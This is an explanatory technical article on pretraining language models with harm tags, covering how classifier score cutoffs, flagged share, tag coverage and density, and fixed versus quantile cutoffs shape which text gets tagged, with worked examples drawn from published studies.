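# Score cutoffs, tagged share and tag schedules in pretraining with harm tags

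## What are harm tags, and what has to be decided when using them?

A harm tag is a special token that developers add to a language model's pretraining text to mark a passage as harmful or, in some schemes, as harmless. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. Developers hope the model will learn what abuse, fraud and dangerous advice look like and associate them with a label, so that the people who run the model can later steer it away from anything the label covers. Harm tags are one use of conditional pretraining, which means pretraining on text joined to tokens that describe it.

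### Why models imitate harmful text, and what deleting it costs

A language model handles text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining it does one exercise over and over. It assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the training procedure then adjusts the model so that the token which really did come next gets a higher probability. For a document x with tokens x₁ to xₙ, training pushes up the sum

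log p(x) = log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

where the upright bar means "given". Nothing in the sum depends on whether anybody would want the text repeated. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a corpus holds 1,000 sentences beginning "Anyone who lives on that street is", and that 300 of them end in an insult. A model that has learned this corpus well will finish the sentence with an insult about 30% of the time, because that is the right answer to the exercise. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, list falsehoods, offensive comments, private information and buggy code among the things that models pick up in this way.

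The simplest remedy is to delete harmful text before training, but this can also remove a lot of other text. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) reports how much of C4, a large corpus of web pages, remained after toxicity filtering at three cutoffs. Removing every document that scored above 0.2 left 85% of the corpus, a cutoff of 0.1 left 57%, and a cutoff of 0.05 left 22%. Lowering the cutoff from 0.1 to 0.05 therefore removed 35% of all the documents, which had scored between those two values.

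Deleting harmful documents can also fail to make a model safer. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained two models with 1.7 billion parameters each, one on raw web data and the other only on documents with the lowest harm score. They then trained both models further on school mathematics problems and measured their attack success rates, the share of harmful requests for which a model produces the harmful output. The rate was 38.8% for the model trained on raw data and 43.8% for the one trained on clean data. They explain that a model that has never seen unsafe text has no chance to learn how to respond to it. They may be right, but a difference of five percentage points between two fairly small models is weak evidence.

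Deletion looks better when the knowledge itself is dangerous. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic removed harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data. Accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33% in relative terms, measured against random guessing, and the model kept its useful abilities. But *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), which argues for filtering and reports that it works, also calls it a "blunt instrument" that removes knowledge somewhat imprecisely.

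Tagging instead keeps the harmful text in training, so the model retains the knowledge, and the tag only has to control when the model writes that way. Tags are therefore a poor way to keep weapons recipes out of a model. They work better for abuse and bad advice, where the problem is the model's output rather than its knowledge.

### From control codes to good and bad tokens

The technique predates harm tags. In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) put a "control code" in front of each stretch of training text. The codes came from information already attached to the text, such as its source, the Reddit forum it appeared on, its web address or the star rating of a review. Their model, with 1.63 billion parameters, learned p(x | c), the probability of a text x given its code c, instead of p(x). When they gave it the opening words "A knife", it wrote a horror scene under one code and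 a satisfied product review under another.

In 2023 two groups applied the idea to harmful text. One of them, Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues at the chipmaker NVIDIA, wrote the description in ordinary words in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (2023). *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) shows their two formats. One added a raw score to the text, as in "toxicity: 0.1", and the other added a short statement that the post was toxic or non-toxic. At inference, when people use the finished model, the prompt claims a toxicity of 0 or announces a non-toxic post. Prabhumoye and colleagues report that the written statement lowered the probability of toxic output by up to 61%.

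Korbak and colleagues used special tokens and a finer unit. They split each document into segments (sentences, or lines in the case of computer code), scored every segment with a classifier, and put a "good" or a "bad" token in front of it. Earlier work had attached codes to whole documents, and they found that tagging by segment worked substantially better. Write h(xᵢ) for the harm score of segment xᵢ, where higher means more harmful, and t for the cutoff, the score at or above which a segment counts as harmful. Training then pushes up

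log p(c₁, x₁, c₂, x₂, …, cₖ, xₖ), with cᵢ = bad if h(xᵢ) ≥ t, and cᵢ = good otherwise.

Each x here is a whole segment, no longer a single token. (Korbak and colleagues state the rule with a reward, for which higher is better, so their inequality points the other way.) The usual rule for joint probabilities splits what each segment contributes into two terms:

log p(cᵢ | everything before) + log p(xᵢ | cᵢ, everything before)

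Training on the first term teaches the model to predict from the context whether the next sentence will be harmful, and training on the second teaches it what a harmful or a harmless sentence looks like at that point.

Suppose the classifier catches 270 of the 300 insults in the thousand sentences about the street and flags nothing else. Then 730 sentences carry the good token, and 30 of those are insults. A model that starts from the good token should therefore end the sentence with an insult about 4% of the time instead of 30%, while a model that starts from the bad token will always do so. The average, weighted by how often each token occurs, is still 30%: 0.73 × 4.1% + 0.27 × 100% = 30%. Tagging has therefore separated the insults without making them rarer in what the model has learned. The remaining 4% comes from insults the classifier missed at that cutoff. A lower cutoff would shrink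 it but put more harmless sentences under the bad token.

At inference, Korbak and colleagues prompt the model with the good tag. For toxicity and private information, they also set the probability of generating either tag to zero, because a model that has learned to predict tags could otherwise generate a bad one and continue from it. Toxic output fell sharply, but the models had only 124 million parameters, which was small even for 2023.

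### Two-sided and one-sided tagging

The scheme with good and bad tokens is two-sided because every passage carries one or the other. Maini and colleagues use a one-sided scheme, with a single warning token that they scatter through harmful text and never put in safe text. Earlier work had fine-tuned finished models on harmful data with special tokens, and they present their scheme as an extension of that work to pretraining. The table shows an invented twenty-word passage in each form. GOOD, BAD and WARNING stand for the special tokens, and the last row assumes that the classifier has flagged the passage as a whole.

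| Form | What the model trains on |
|---|---|
| Plain | The parcel arrived on Monday. Anyone who lives on that street is scum. The courier left it by the gate. |
| Two-sided | GOOD The parcel arrived on Monday. BAD Anyone who lives on that street is scum. GOOD The courier left it by the gate. |
| One-sided | The parcel arrived on Monday. Anyone who lives WARNING on that street is scum. The courier left it by the gate. |

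The last row has one warning token because Maini and colleagues insert tags amounting to 5% of a passage's length. They choose the positions at random, so the warning could also have appeared in the sentence about the parcel.

The position of a tag changes what the model can learn from it. When a tag starts a sentence, the model predicts every word of that sentence with the label in view. If developers instead insert a warning with a 5% chance at each position of a harmful passage, the model predicts the words before the first warning as if they were plain text, and that warning comes after about twenty tokens on average. However, the probability the model gives the warning token then serves as a running estimate of how likely the text is to be harmful. In a well-trained model, this probability should be 5% times the chance that the text so far belongs to a harmful passage, which is about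 4% for text that is 80% likely to be harmful and almost zero for plainly safe text.

Maini and colleagues use this gauge to steer generation, since a one-sided scheme has no good token to put in the prompt. Their procedure, Safe Beam Search, keeps several candidate continuations as the model writes. At each step it checks how probable the warning token would be as the next token after each candidate, discards the half with the highest probabilities, and keeps the most likely continuations among the rest. Their safety results do not isolate the effect of the tag, because the same models also trained on rewritten versions of harmful text, examples of refusals and moral lessons.

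Steering of this kind works only if the model has learned to predict the tag, and developers can choose whether to train it to do so. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii et al., 2026) replaces the bare tag with a short first-person comment on the passage, which another model writes using a list of values. A special token introduces each comment, but the training objective excludes that token. The model therefore learns to write the comment but not to predict the token before it, so Safe Beam Search would have no learned probability for the token to measure.

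### Flagged share, tag coverage and tag density

Descriptions of tagging contain many small percentages that look similar but measure different things. An invented example is a corpus of 100 billion tokens with one-sided tagging.

- Passages whose harm score reaches the cutoff make up 6 billion tokens. The flagged share, the fraction of corpus tokens at or above the cutoff, is 6%.
- The developers leave the tags off a random tenth of those passages, so 5.4 billion of the 6 billion tokens sit in passages with tags. Tag coverage, the fraction of text due to receive a tag that actually carries one in training, is 90%.
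- Inside the tagged passages they insert 5 warning tokens for every 100 tokens of text. Tag density, the number of tags in a flagged passage relative to its length, is 5%.

That makes 270 million warning tokens in total, less than 0.3% of the training tokens. Suppose the developers now switch the same corpus to two-sided tagging, with one tag for each twenty-token sentence. Even if the flagged share, coverage and density stay the same, the training data now contains 4.5 billion tags instead of 270 million, because harmless text is tagged too.

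Projects tend to report only the figure they set or measured. Minder and colleagues ran the classifier from *Safety Pretraining*, which scores documents from 0 to 5, over a corpus of 500 billion tokens. Documents with a score of 3 or more came to 27.6 billion tokens, a flagged share of 5.5%. They then commented on an equal amount of harmless text, so about 10% of their documents carry a comment. The 5% in Maini and colleagues is a density, so it is unrelated to either number. Korbak and colleagues left the tags off a random 1% of sentences, which is a coverage of 99% and doesn't measure how much of the text was harmful.

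Density also affects coverage. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) reuses the warning token from *Safety Pretraining* and describes inserting it with a 5% chance at each token position. Under that rule, a harmful passage of 20 tokens has a 36% chance of getting no tag (0.95 to the 20th power), compared with 0.6% for a passage of 100 tokens. If the harmful passages are short, a developer who chooses a low density can unintentionally lose a substantial part of the coverage.

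### The four decisions

Pretraining with harm tags requires choosing the cutoff, the amount of tagging, the schedule and the prompt. The cutoff determines which passages count as harmful and, for a given corpus and classifier, what share is flagged. Choosing the amount of tagging means setting its coverage and density and deciding whether to tag one side or both.

The schedule is the stretch of pretraining in which tags appear. Tags can appear from the first token, start later, or stop before the end. Sam and colleagues started a package of safety measures that included tags after 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining. The best starting point depended on how they later generated text from the model, so a developer can't assume that starting early is safest. The last decision is whether to tag the prompt at inference. The prompt can open with a good token, if the scheme has one, or carry no tag, like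 almost all prompts from ordinary users.

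## How does a score cutoff determine how much text is tagged?

Developers set the cutoff as a point on a classifier's scale. The share of text above it depends on how scores are distributed across the corpus, so the same cutoff can flag 0.1% of passages in one collection and nearly 20% in another.

### From scores to a flagged share

Let F(t) be the fraction of corpus tokens whose harm score lies below t. This function is the cumulative distribution of harm scores. The rest of the corpus scores t or more, so

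flagged share = 1 − F(t)

Raising the cutoff lowers the tagged share by the fraction of text that scores between the old cutoff and the new one. If scores were spread evenly from 0 to 1, each increase of 0.1 would lower the tagged share by ten percentage points. But most text is harmless and scores near 0, so an increase there removes the tag from far more text than an equal increase higher up.

Prabhumoye and colleagues measured this on a corpus of 339 billion tokens, most of it web pages from the public archive Common Crawl. They cut the corpus into samples of 2,000 tokens and scored each one with Perspective, a commercial service that rates the toxicity of text from 0 to 1. The samples are about equally long, so the share of samples tagged is close to the share of tokens tagged.

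| Cutoff | Samples at or above it |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 65.4% |
| 0.2 | 26.4% |
| 0.5 | 4.1% |

Raising the cutoff from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the flagged share by 39 percentage points. Raising it from 0.2 to 0.5 lowers the share by another 22 points, to 4%. A developer who misplaces the cutoff by 0.02 would therefore change the flagged share by about 8 points between 0.1 and 0.2, but by less than 0.2 points, on average, above 0.5. The C4 figures given earlier follow the same pattern.

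The overall figure also hides large differences between sources. At a cutoff of 0.5, Prabhumoye and colleagues found that 18% of the samples from BookCorpus2, a collection of books, were toxic. The figure was 11% for a set of stories taken from the web, under 1% for Wikipedia and for the code site GitHub, and 0.1% for a set of abstracts from the US National Institutes of Health. The flagged share of a corpus is the average of its sources' flagged shares, weighted by how much of the corpus each one supplies. Suppose nine tenths of a corpus comes from sources with a flagged share of 1% and one tenth from books with 18%. The total is 2.7%. If the developers double the books to a fifth of the corpus, it rises to 4.4%, although nobody has touched the cutoff. (A quantile cutoff would move to keep the share fixed.)

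A scheme can also have two cutoffs. Prabhumoye and colleagues described a sample as toxic if it scored 0.5 or more and as non-toxic if it scored below 0.1. They added no description to samples in between, which make up 61% of the corpus. They also skipped a random tenth of the toxic samples, so the toxic description appeared on 3.7% of all samples instead of 4.1%. In the version with written statements, they skipped a tenth of the non-toxic samples too, which left 65% of the corpus with no description. Leaving out the middle band is attractive because a classifier is most likely to be wrong about borderline samples. However, it means that "4% toxic" does not imply the other 96% was labeled non-toxic.

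### What classifier errors do to the flagged text

So far the flagged share only counts scores. To find out how much of the flagged text is harmful, three more quantities are necessary:

- r, the fraction of the corpus that is truly harmful
- q, the classifier's recall, which is the fraction of harmful text that it flags
- f, its false-positive rate, which is the fraction of harmless text that it flags

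Harmful text that the classifier catches makes up rq of the corpus. Harmless text makes up 1 − r of the corpus, and the classifier wrongly flags a fraction f of it. Adding the two gives

flagged share s = rq + (1 − r)f

The purity of the flagged text, meaning the fraction of it that is harmful, is

purity = rq / s

The classifier misses a fraction 1 − q of the harmful text, and this stays in the unflagged part, which makes up 1 − s of the corpus. The residual harm, meaning the fraction of unflagged text that is harmful, is therefore

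residual harm = r(1 − q) / (1 − s)

The cutoff t determines q and f, the shares of harmful and harmless passages that are tagged. Each share is 1 − F(t), where F is the cumulative distribution of scores for that kind of text, so both fall as the cutoff rises. A useful classifier has a range of cutoffs where f is close to zero and q is still high.

We can compare two cutoffs for the same classifier on a hypothetical corpus of 20,000 passages of equal length, 1,000 of them harmful (r = 5%).

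| | Loose cutoff (q = 0.90, f = 0.05) | Strict cutoff (q = 0.60, f = 0.005) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful passages flagged | 900 | 600 |
| Harmless passages flagged | 950 | 95 |
| Flagged share | 9.25% | 3.5% |
| Purity | 48.6% | 86% |
| Harmful passages missed | 100 of 18,150 | 400 of 19,305 |
| Residual harm | 0.55% | 2.1% |

Harmless passages outnumber harmful ones by 19 to 1, so even a 5% false-positive rate makes more than half of the flagged text harmless. The strict cutoff mostly avoids this but leaves four times as many harmful passages unflagged.

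Two-sided tagging puts the residual harm under the good token, like the missed insults in the street example, while one-sided tagging leaves it in untagged text. Low purity instead puts harmless sentences under the bad token or scatters warnings through them.

Moving from the strict cutoff to the loose one flags 1,155 more passages, of which only 300 (26%) are harmful. The table's average for the loose cutoff is higher, at 48.6%, because it also includes the passages that the strict cutoff already flagged. The 26% figure is more useful to a developer considering a lower cutoff, because it covers only the passages that the change would add.

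Purity depends on the corpus as much as on the classifier. If only 1% of the corpus is harmful, the same loose cutoff flags 5.85% of the text, and only 15% of the flagged text is harmful. False positives alone make up (1 − r)f of the corpus, so a flagged share of 6% doesn't mean that about 6% of the corpus is harmful. Rearranging the formula gives the true rate as r = (s − f) / (q − f), but when harm is rare, a small error in f changes the result a lot. With s = 5.85% and q = 0.90, a false-positive rate of 5% gives r = 1%, while a rate of 4% gives r = 2.2%.

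For the same reason, the accuracy scores in research papers are a poor guide to purity. Papers usually report F1, the harmonic mean of recall and precision (another name for purity). Anthropic scanned an entire pretraining corpus with a small classifier that had an F1 of 0.94 on a synthetic test set. If half of such a test set were harmful, and precision and recall were both 0.94, the false-positive rate would be 6%. At those rates, purity would be 45% on a corpus with 5% harmful text.

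### The 0–5 scale and its errors

Maini and colleagues use a 0–5 rubric in which mild profanity or a passing mention of alcohol scores 1, and stereotypes, non-graphic sexual content or brief mentions of self-harm score 3. Slurs, extremist beliefs and detailed references to illegal activities score 4, and hate speech, threats and instructions for harmful acts score 5. A passage receives the highest score for which it qualifies, so one slur in a long, otherwise polite text is enough for a 4.

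They tested their classifiers on 3,001 texts that a larger language model, GPT-4o-mini, had scored with the same rubric. If a score of 3 or more from GPT-4o-mini counts as truly harmful, then 151 of these texts are harmful, which is 5.0%. One of the two classifiers is a small text-embedding model (a model that turns text into a list of numbers), which they fine-tuned to predict the score. Their counts for it give these rates at each possible cutoff:

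| Cutoff | Flagged share | Recall | Purity | Residual harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.1% | 91% | 25% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 12.3% | 85% | 35% | 0.9% |
| 3 | 6.6% | 68% | 52% | 1.7% |
| 4 | 3.6% | 46% | 64% | 2.8% |
| 5 | 2.4% | 33% | 69% | 3.4% |

The pattern matches the invented example, but the classifier is worse. No cutoff gives both high recall and high purity. Even among texts with the classifier's top score, GPT-4o-mini scored nearly a third below 3. These rates are based on only 151 harmful texts and on the assumption that GPT-4o-mini's scores are correct, so the trend from row to row is more reliable than any single percentage.

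Whole-number scores also make the flagged share change in jumps. No cutoff in the table flags 5% of the texts, because raising the cutoff from 3 to 4 lowers the share from 6.6% to 3.6%. *Follow the Gradient* (2026), which applies the same rubric to every document in a training set, describes a way to reach an exact target. When the limit falls in the middle of the documents with scores of 4 and 5, a random draw determines which documents with the boundary score fall on each side. The drawback is that two documents with the same score can be treated differently.

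Maini and colleagues insert warning tokens into "every segment identified as unsafe". That phrase doesn't specify which scores count as unsafe on a scale with five levels above zero. Flagging scores of 1 and up would cover five times as much of the test set as flagging scores of 4 and up. Minder and colleagues used a cutoff of 3.

Maini and colleagues score each text with two classifiers and use the higher score. The second classifier is Qwen 2.5-7B, a general language model that reads the rubric as a prompt. A text reaches the cutoff if either classifier scores it that high, so the flagged share should be at least the larger of the two separate shares and at most their sum. At a cutoff of 3, the embedding model flagged 6.6% of the test texts and Qwen flagged 4.5%, which add up to 11.1%. The published counts for the combination come to 11.8%, so the three sets of counts are slightly inconsistent.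 Compared with the embedding model alone, the combination raised recall from 68% to 87% and lowered purity from 52% to 37%. Maini and colleagues accept the lower purity because they care most about keeping unsafe text out of their clean data, and they acknowledge that the combination gives positive scores to many texts that deserve a 0.

That priority makes sense for filtering, where the aim is to leave clean text behind, but it suits tagging less well, because a tag should describe the text it is attached to. Some false positives are silly. One model that Maini and colleagues tried gave a score of 4 to an article about motorised sunglasses, citing "suggestion of self-harm and potential radiation exposure".

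An audit by Minder and colleagues suggests that purity can be far lower on real web text than in the table. They took 975 documents that the classifier had scored 5 and had a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, rescore them. It confirmed 2.7% as severe and gave 61% a score of 0 or 1. Typical false positives included domain registration records, spam written for search engines, chemical safety data sheets and source code. Of the documents that the classifier had scored 3, the stronger model gave 85% a lower score, which puts them below the cutoff that Minder and colleagues had set.

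If only 15% of all the flagged text deserved its flag, the correctly flagged text would make up about 0.8% of the corpus, rather than 5.5%. This is a rough guess because the proportion will differ between scores of 3, 4 and 5. The audit also sampled only documents that scored 3 or more, so it doesn't measure how much harmful text the classifier missed, and the model used for the audit can also be wrong. Still, when a strong model's labels contradict most of a classifier's top scores, a developer has good reason to read a few hundred flagged documents before trusting the flagged share.

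### Text about harm and harmful text

Many false positives come from pages that discuss something harmful without promoting it. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) therefore sorts web pages into three classes. A toxic page promotes harm or gives instructions for it. A topical page discusses harm neutrally or helpfully, as news reports and clinical guidelines do. A safe page has nothing to do with harm. The scheme covers hate and violence, sexual content, illegal activities, self-inflicted harm, and ideological harm such as health misinformation.

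They wrote a detailed prompt for the language model GPT-4 Omni and ran it on three million pages, one million each from Common Crawl, which is a raw archive, and C4 and FineWeb, which are filtered collections. The last column adds the toxic and topical classes. It is an upper limit because a page could be toxic under one harm and topical under another, and so be counted twice.

| Source | Toxic pages | Topical pages | Toxic or topical, at most |
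|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 4.1% | 3.4% | 7.5% |
| C4 | 2.1% | 6.8% | 8.9% |
| FineWeb | 3.9% | 10.6% | 14.5% |

The ranking of the sources depends on whether the classifier responds to a page's subject or its intent. Common Crawl has the most toxic pages, over half of them sexual. FineWeb has the most pages about harm, because its filters favour news, health and law over shopping sites. A classifier that responds to subject would therefore flag about twice as much of FineWeb as of Common Crawl, while one that responds to intent would flag slightly less of FineWeb than of Common Crawl.

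Suppose a classifier flags every toxic page, 30% of the topical pages and nothing else. It flags 5.1% of pages on Common Crawl, of which 80% are toxic, and 7.1% on FineWeb, of which 55% are toxic. The classifier and cutoff are the same for both, and the difference comes entirely from how much of each source is journalism, medicine and law. If developers tag that material as harmful, the model learns to associate the label with a subject, including advice that someone in trouble might need.

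These rates also contain errors. Mendu and colleagues checked the prompt against 491 pages that two experts had labelled, and for toxic pages it had a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.79. It did worst on ideological harm and on hate and violence, where recall was about 0.6. They attribute the poor result on hate and violence to pages that merely report a hateful statement or a violent incident. They deliberately filled the test set with difficult and harmful pages, so the precision would not carry over to a random sample of the web. Harmless pages are far more common there but also easier to recognise, so it's hard to predict whether precision would be higher or lower.

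Perspective, the service that Prabhumoye and colleagues used, had a precision of 0.80 but a recall of only 0.51 on the same pages. Mendu and colleagues attribute the low recall to its training, which focused on hate, sexual content and bias. Perspective could easily miss a polite page that recommends starvation diets. It flagged 4.1% of one corpus at a cutoff of 0.5, and the prompt also labeled 4.1% of Common Crawl as toxic. Because the two methods detect different kinds of text, this match is a coincidence and doesn't confirm that about 4% of the web is harmful.

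### Sentences, documents and tokens

The flagged share also depends on how much text each score covers. Korbak and colleagues scored toxicity sentence by sentence because their classifier was trained mostly on short online comments. When they tested filtering as an alternative method, they averaged the sentence scores in each document. Other projects use the highest score instead, as Maini and colleagues do after splitting long texts into chunks that fit the embedding model.

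In an invented example, a corpus has 1,000 documents of 50 sentences each, and 60 of the documents contain two insulting sentences each. The classifier gives every insult a score of 0.9 and every other sentence 0.02, and the cutoff is 0.5.

| What gets the score | Sentences in flagged text | Flagged share | Purity, by sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each sentence | 120 of 50,000 | 0.24% | 100% |
| Each document, by its average | 0 of 50,000 | 0% | none flagged |
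| Each document, by its maximum | 3,000 of 50,000 | 6% | 4% |

A document with two insults has an average score of about 0.06, so averaging flags none of the 60 documents with insults. Taking the maximum flags all 60, including the 48 harmless sentences in each. The flagged share rises from zero to 6%, even though the classifier made no mistakes and the cutoff stayed the same. A cutoff therefore means little unless the developers also report what they scored and how they combined the scores.

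Prabhumoye and colleagues had this problem with long documents. Perspective accepts about 4,000 tokens at a time, but their models trained on shorter samples, and a score for a whole document can be wrong for the part that ends up in a given sample. Splitting a long document and averaging the scores of its pieces also gave inaccurate results. They therefore cut the text into 2,000-token samples and scored each one.

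Taking the maximum makes false positives more likely in long documents, because each extra chunk is another chance for one. If the classifier wrongly flags a fraction g of harmless chunks, and its errors are independent, it flags a harmless document of n chunks with probability 1 − (1 − g)ⁿ. Mendu and colleagues ran Perspective on chunks of 500 characters and kept the highest score. A page of 2,000 tokens has about 20 such chunks, so an error rate of 1% per chunk would become 18% for the page if errors were independent. The true figure is lower because errors on the same page tend to occur together. A developer who picks a cutoff by testing it on short passages and then applies it to the maximum over long documents will still flag more than expected.

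The share of documents above the cutoff can differ from their share of tokens, and the share of tokens is what matters for training. It equals the share of documents multiplied by the average length of a flagged document and divided by the average length of all documents. If 10 out of 100 documents are above the cutoff and average 300 tokens, while the other 90 average 1,000, the flagged documents are 10% of the total but hold only 3.2% of the tokens. In practice the gap can be small. The documents to which Minder and colleagues added comments, half of them harmful by token count, made up about 10% of all documents and 11% of the tokens. The rates that Mendu and colleagues report for Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb are shares of documents, so they approximate shares of tokens only if toxic pages are about as long as the rest.

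## Should the cutoff be a fixed score or a quantile?

Developers can fix the score, for example at 0.5, and accept whatever flagged share follows. Or they can fix the share, for example at 5%, and move the cutoff until 5% of the corpus lies at or above it, which makes it a quantile cutoff. If F(t) is again the fraction of corpus tokens that score below t, a flagged share of s needs the cutoff t for which

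F(t) = 1 − s

On a single corpus with a single classifier, the choice makes no difference. If a cutoff of 0.5 flags 4% of the text, flagging the top 4% picks out the same passages. The choice matters only when developers add a source, collect a newer crawl of the web or replace the classifier. A fixed score then keeps the tag's meaning roughly constant while the flagged share changes, and a quantile does the reverse.

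The main tagging experiments can't settle whether a fixed score or a quantile is better, because Korbak and colleagues and Prabhumoye and colleagues each used one classifier and one corpus per task, and neither group compared the two rules. A direct test would require training two models on a second corpus with a different spread of scores, one using the cutoff score from the first corpus and the other using the tagged share from the first corpus.

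### A forum and an encyclopedia

Suppose a corpus has 10,000 forum passages and 10,000 encyclopedia passages, all equally long. The forum has plenty of insults. The encyclopedia has almost none, but some of its articles cover grim subjects and score between 0.1 and 0.5. The numbers below are invented.

| Rule | Forum cutoff | Forum passages flagged | Encyclopedia cutoff | Encyclopedia passages flagged | Flagged share |
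|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed score of 0.5 | 0.5 | 1,200 | 0.5 | 20 | 6.1% |
| Top 5% of the whole corpus | 0.6 | 990 | 0.6 | 10 | 5% |
| Top 5% of each source | 0.8 | 500 | 0.1 | 500 | 5% |

The fixed score and the corpus-wide quantile give similar results here, and both put nearly all the tags on the forum. The separate quantiles give each source 500 tags, whether or not it has 500 harmful passages. In the encyclopedia, 480 of the 500 flagged passages score below 0.5. These would be passages such as the history of a massacre, the symptoms of a sexually transmitted disease, the biography of a murderer or the origin of a racial slur. In the forum, 700 posts that score between 0.5 and 0.8 lose their tags, and in a two-sided scheme they would get the good token. A model trained on this corpus would learn that the tag means "grim by the standards of its source", so the tag would be useless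 for steering the model away from abuse.

The corpus-wide quantile has a milder version of the same problem. Suppose the next crawl has twice as many forum posts, with the same spread of scores. The fixed score now flags 2,420 of 30,000 passages, or 8.1%. To keep the tagged share at 5%, the quantile cutoff has to rise from 0.6 to about 0.7. The same post, with a score of 0.65, would be tagged in the first crawl but not in the second. If both crawls go into the same training run, the model is trained on the same kind of insult with and without a tag.

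A constant share is useful because developers know in advance how many tagged passages the model will see. They can get most of this benefit with a fixed score if they measure the flagged share in every new batch and investigate any large change.

### A fixed score can change its meaning too

A fixed score has a constant meaning only if the classifier is calibrated, which means that 70% of the passages scoring 0.7 are harmful, and likewise for every other score. A classifier that is calibrated on its test set can be badly off on a real corpus if harmful text is rarer there, which also lowers purity.

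Suppose that half of the test set is harmful and that the classifier is calibrated on it. Suppose also that harmful passages look alike everywhere, as do harmless ones, so sources differ only in r, the fraction of their text that is harmful. Bayes' rule then gives the odds that a passage is harmful:

odds = score / (1 − score) × r / (1 − r)

For a score of 0.9, the first factor is 9. On a forum where 10% of passages are harmful, the second factor is 1/9, so a passage with that score has a 50% chance of being harmful. In an encyclopedia where 0.1% of passages are harmful, a passage with the same score has a 0.9% chance. It would need a score of 0.999 to reach 50%.

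Classifiers don't treat all sources alike, which is an argument for separate quantiles. But if sources differ mainly in how much harm they contain, a cleaner source like the encyclopedia needs a higher cutoff than the forum. In the invented corpus, separate quantiles instead lowered the encyclopedia's cutoff to 0.1. A better way to set each source's cutoff is to read a few hundred of its passages at different scores and find the score at which, say, half are harmful.

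### The cutoffs that Korbak and colleagues used

Korbak and colleagues used a cutoff of 5.6 × 10⁻⁴ for toxicity and 0 for both personal data and code style. The positive sign of the toxicity cutoff doesn't fit their rule. They define a sentence's reward as the negative of its probability of toxicity, so no reward is above zero, and no sentence could reach a cutoff of +0.00056 and receive the good token.

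The number makes sense as a harm score with the minus sign removed. A sentence gets the good token if its probability of toxicity is at most 0.00056, or about 1 in 1,800. The settings of the toxicity model they released, Hugging Face's *hungry_saha*, also list the threshold as a positive 0.00056. (Hugging Face is a site where developers share models.)

Korbak and colleagues set the cutoff so strictly that only about the safest 5% of sentences got the good token, as they explain in replies to readers of a blog post about the paper. The other 95% got the bad token, so most of the text tagged as bad is ordinary.

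They chose this cutoff by trying several and keeping the one that gave the best combination of low toxicity and closeness to GPT-3, a much larger model. Anthropic reports that it also tuned its cutoff by results when it filtered weapons information, aiming for a large drop in harmful capabilities and a small drop in harmless ones. A cutoff chosen by results is neither a fixed standard of harm nor a target share, and developers would have to tune it again for a new corpus.

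Still, the candidates were probably percentiles. Kejian Shi, a co-author of the paper, seems to be the Hugging Face user kejian, whose account holds several of the paper's models. The settings of a related model, *cpsc-quark10-base* (kejian, 2023), divide sentences from the same collection into ten bands, each with its own tag. The thresholds have no explanation there, but they look like deciles, the scores that divide a collection into ten equal parts. The left column of the table is based on the assumption that they are deciles.

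| Sentences at or below the score | Toxicity score |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.00058 |
| 20% | 0.00062 |
| 30% | 0.00066 |
| 40% | 0.00071 |
| 50% | 0.00078 |
| 60% | 0.00090 |
| 70% | 0.00114 |
| 80% | 0.00197 |
| 90% | 0.01029 |
| 100% | 0.9992 |

The released model fits this reading, since 0.00056 is just below the 10% row and about 5% of sentences got the good token. Another model in the same series has "log5" in its name, and its settings on Hugging Face begin with a threshold of 0.0005623, which is probably the fifth percentile before rounding.

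If the table is right, the scores are crowded at the low end, with 40% of all sentences between 0.00058 and 0.00078. Rounding the cutoff from 0.00056 to 0.0006 would raise the share of sentences with the good token from about 5% to about 14%, so for a cutoff in this range the percentile is far more informative than the score. The order of sentences in this range also probably has little to do with toxicity, since a difference of 0.0002 between two harmless sentences could easily come from their length or subject.

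Korbak and colleagues filtered documents by average score, setting the cutoff at "a certain percentile" of document rewards. The cutoffs were 7.8 × 10⁻⁴ for toxicity, 2.86 × 10⁻⁴ for personal data and 2.36 × 10⁻³ for code style. In replies to readers, they said they kept the best 25%. However, their code's documentation, as reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *pretraining-with-human-feedback*, labels the models "Filtering median", and a median cutoff would keep 50%.

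Both descriptions could be right for toxicity. The filtering cutoff of 0.00078 matches the median sentence score in the table, but a single toxic sentence can raise a whole document's average score. Even if every sentence had the lowest score in its band, the average over all sentences would be about 0.0018, more than twice the median. A cutoff at the median sentence score would therefore keep well under half of the documents, and a quarter is plausible. This explanation is a guess, but it shows that readers can also misread a percentile when nobody states whether it refers to sentences or documents.

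Prabhumoye and colleagues used a cutoff of 0.5 for toxic text, about 900 times as high as Korbak and colleagues' cutoff, and flagged 4% of their samples, compared with 95% for Korbak and colleagues. The two cutoffs aren't directly comparable, because Prabhumoye and colleagues scored 2,000 tokens at a time with Perspective, whereas Korbak and colleagues scored single sentences with Detoxify, an open-source classifier. The groups also used the tag for different purposes. Prabhumoye and colleagues wanted to mark only the clear cases, while Korbak and colleagues wanted to separate the very safest sentences from everything else.

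### When most passages score zero

For personal data, the harm score is the number of pieces of personal data per character, as counted by a detector that looks for things like email addresses, phone numbers and names. With a cutoff of 0, a sentence gets the good token only if the detector finds nothing in it. For code, the score is the number of violations of a Python style guide per character, and a line gets the good token only if it has none. In both cases the rule must flag only scores above 0, because flagging scores at or above 0 would flag the whole corpus.

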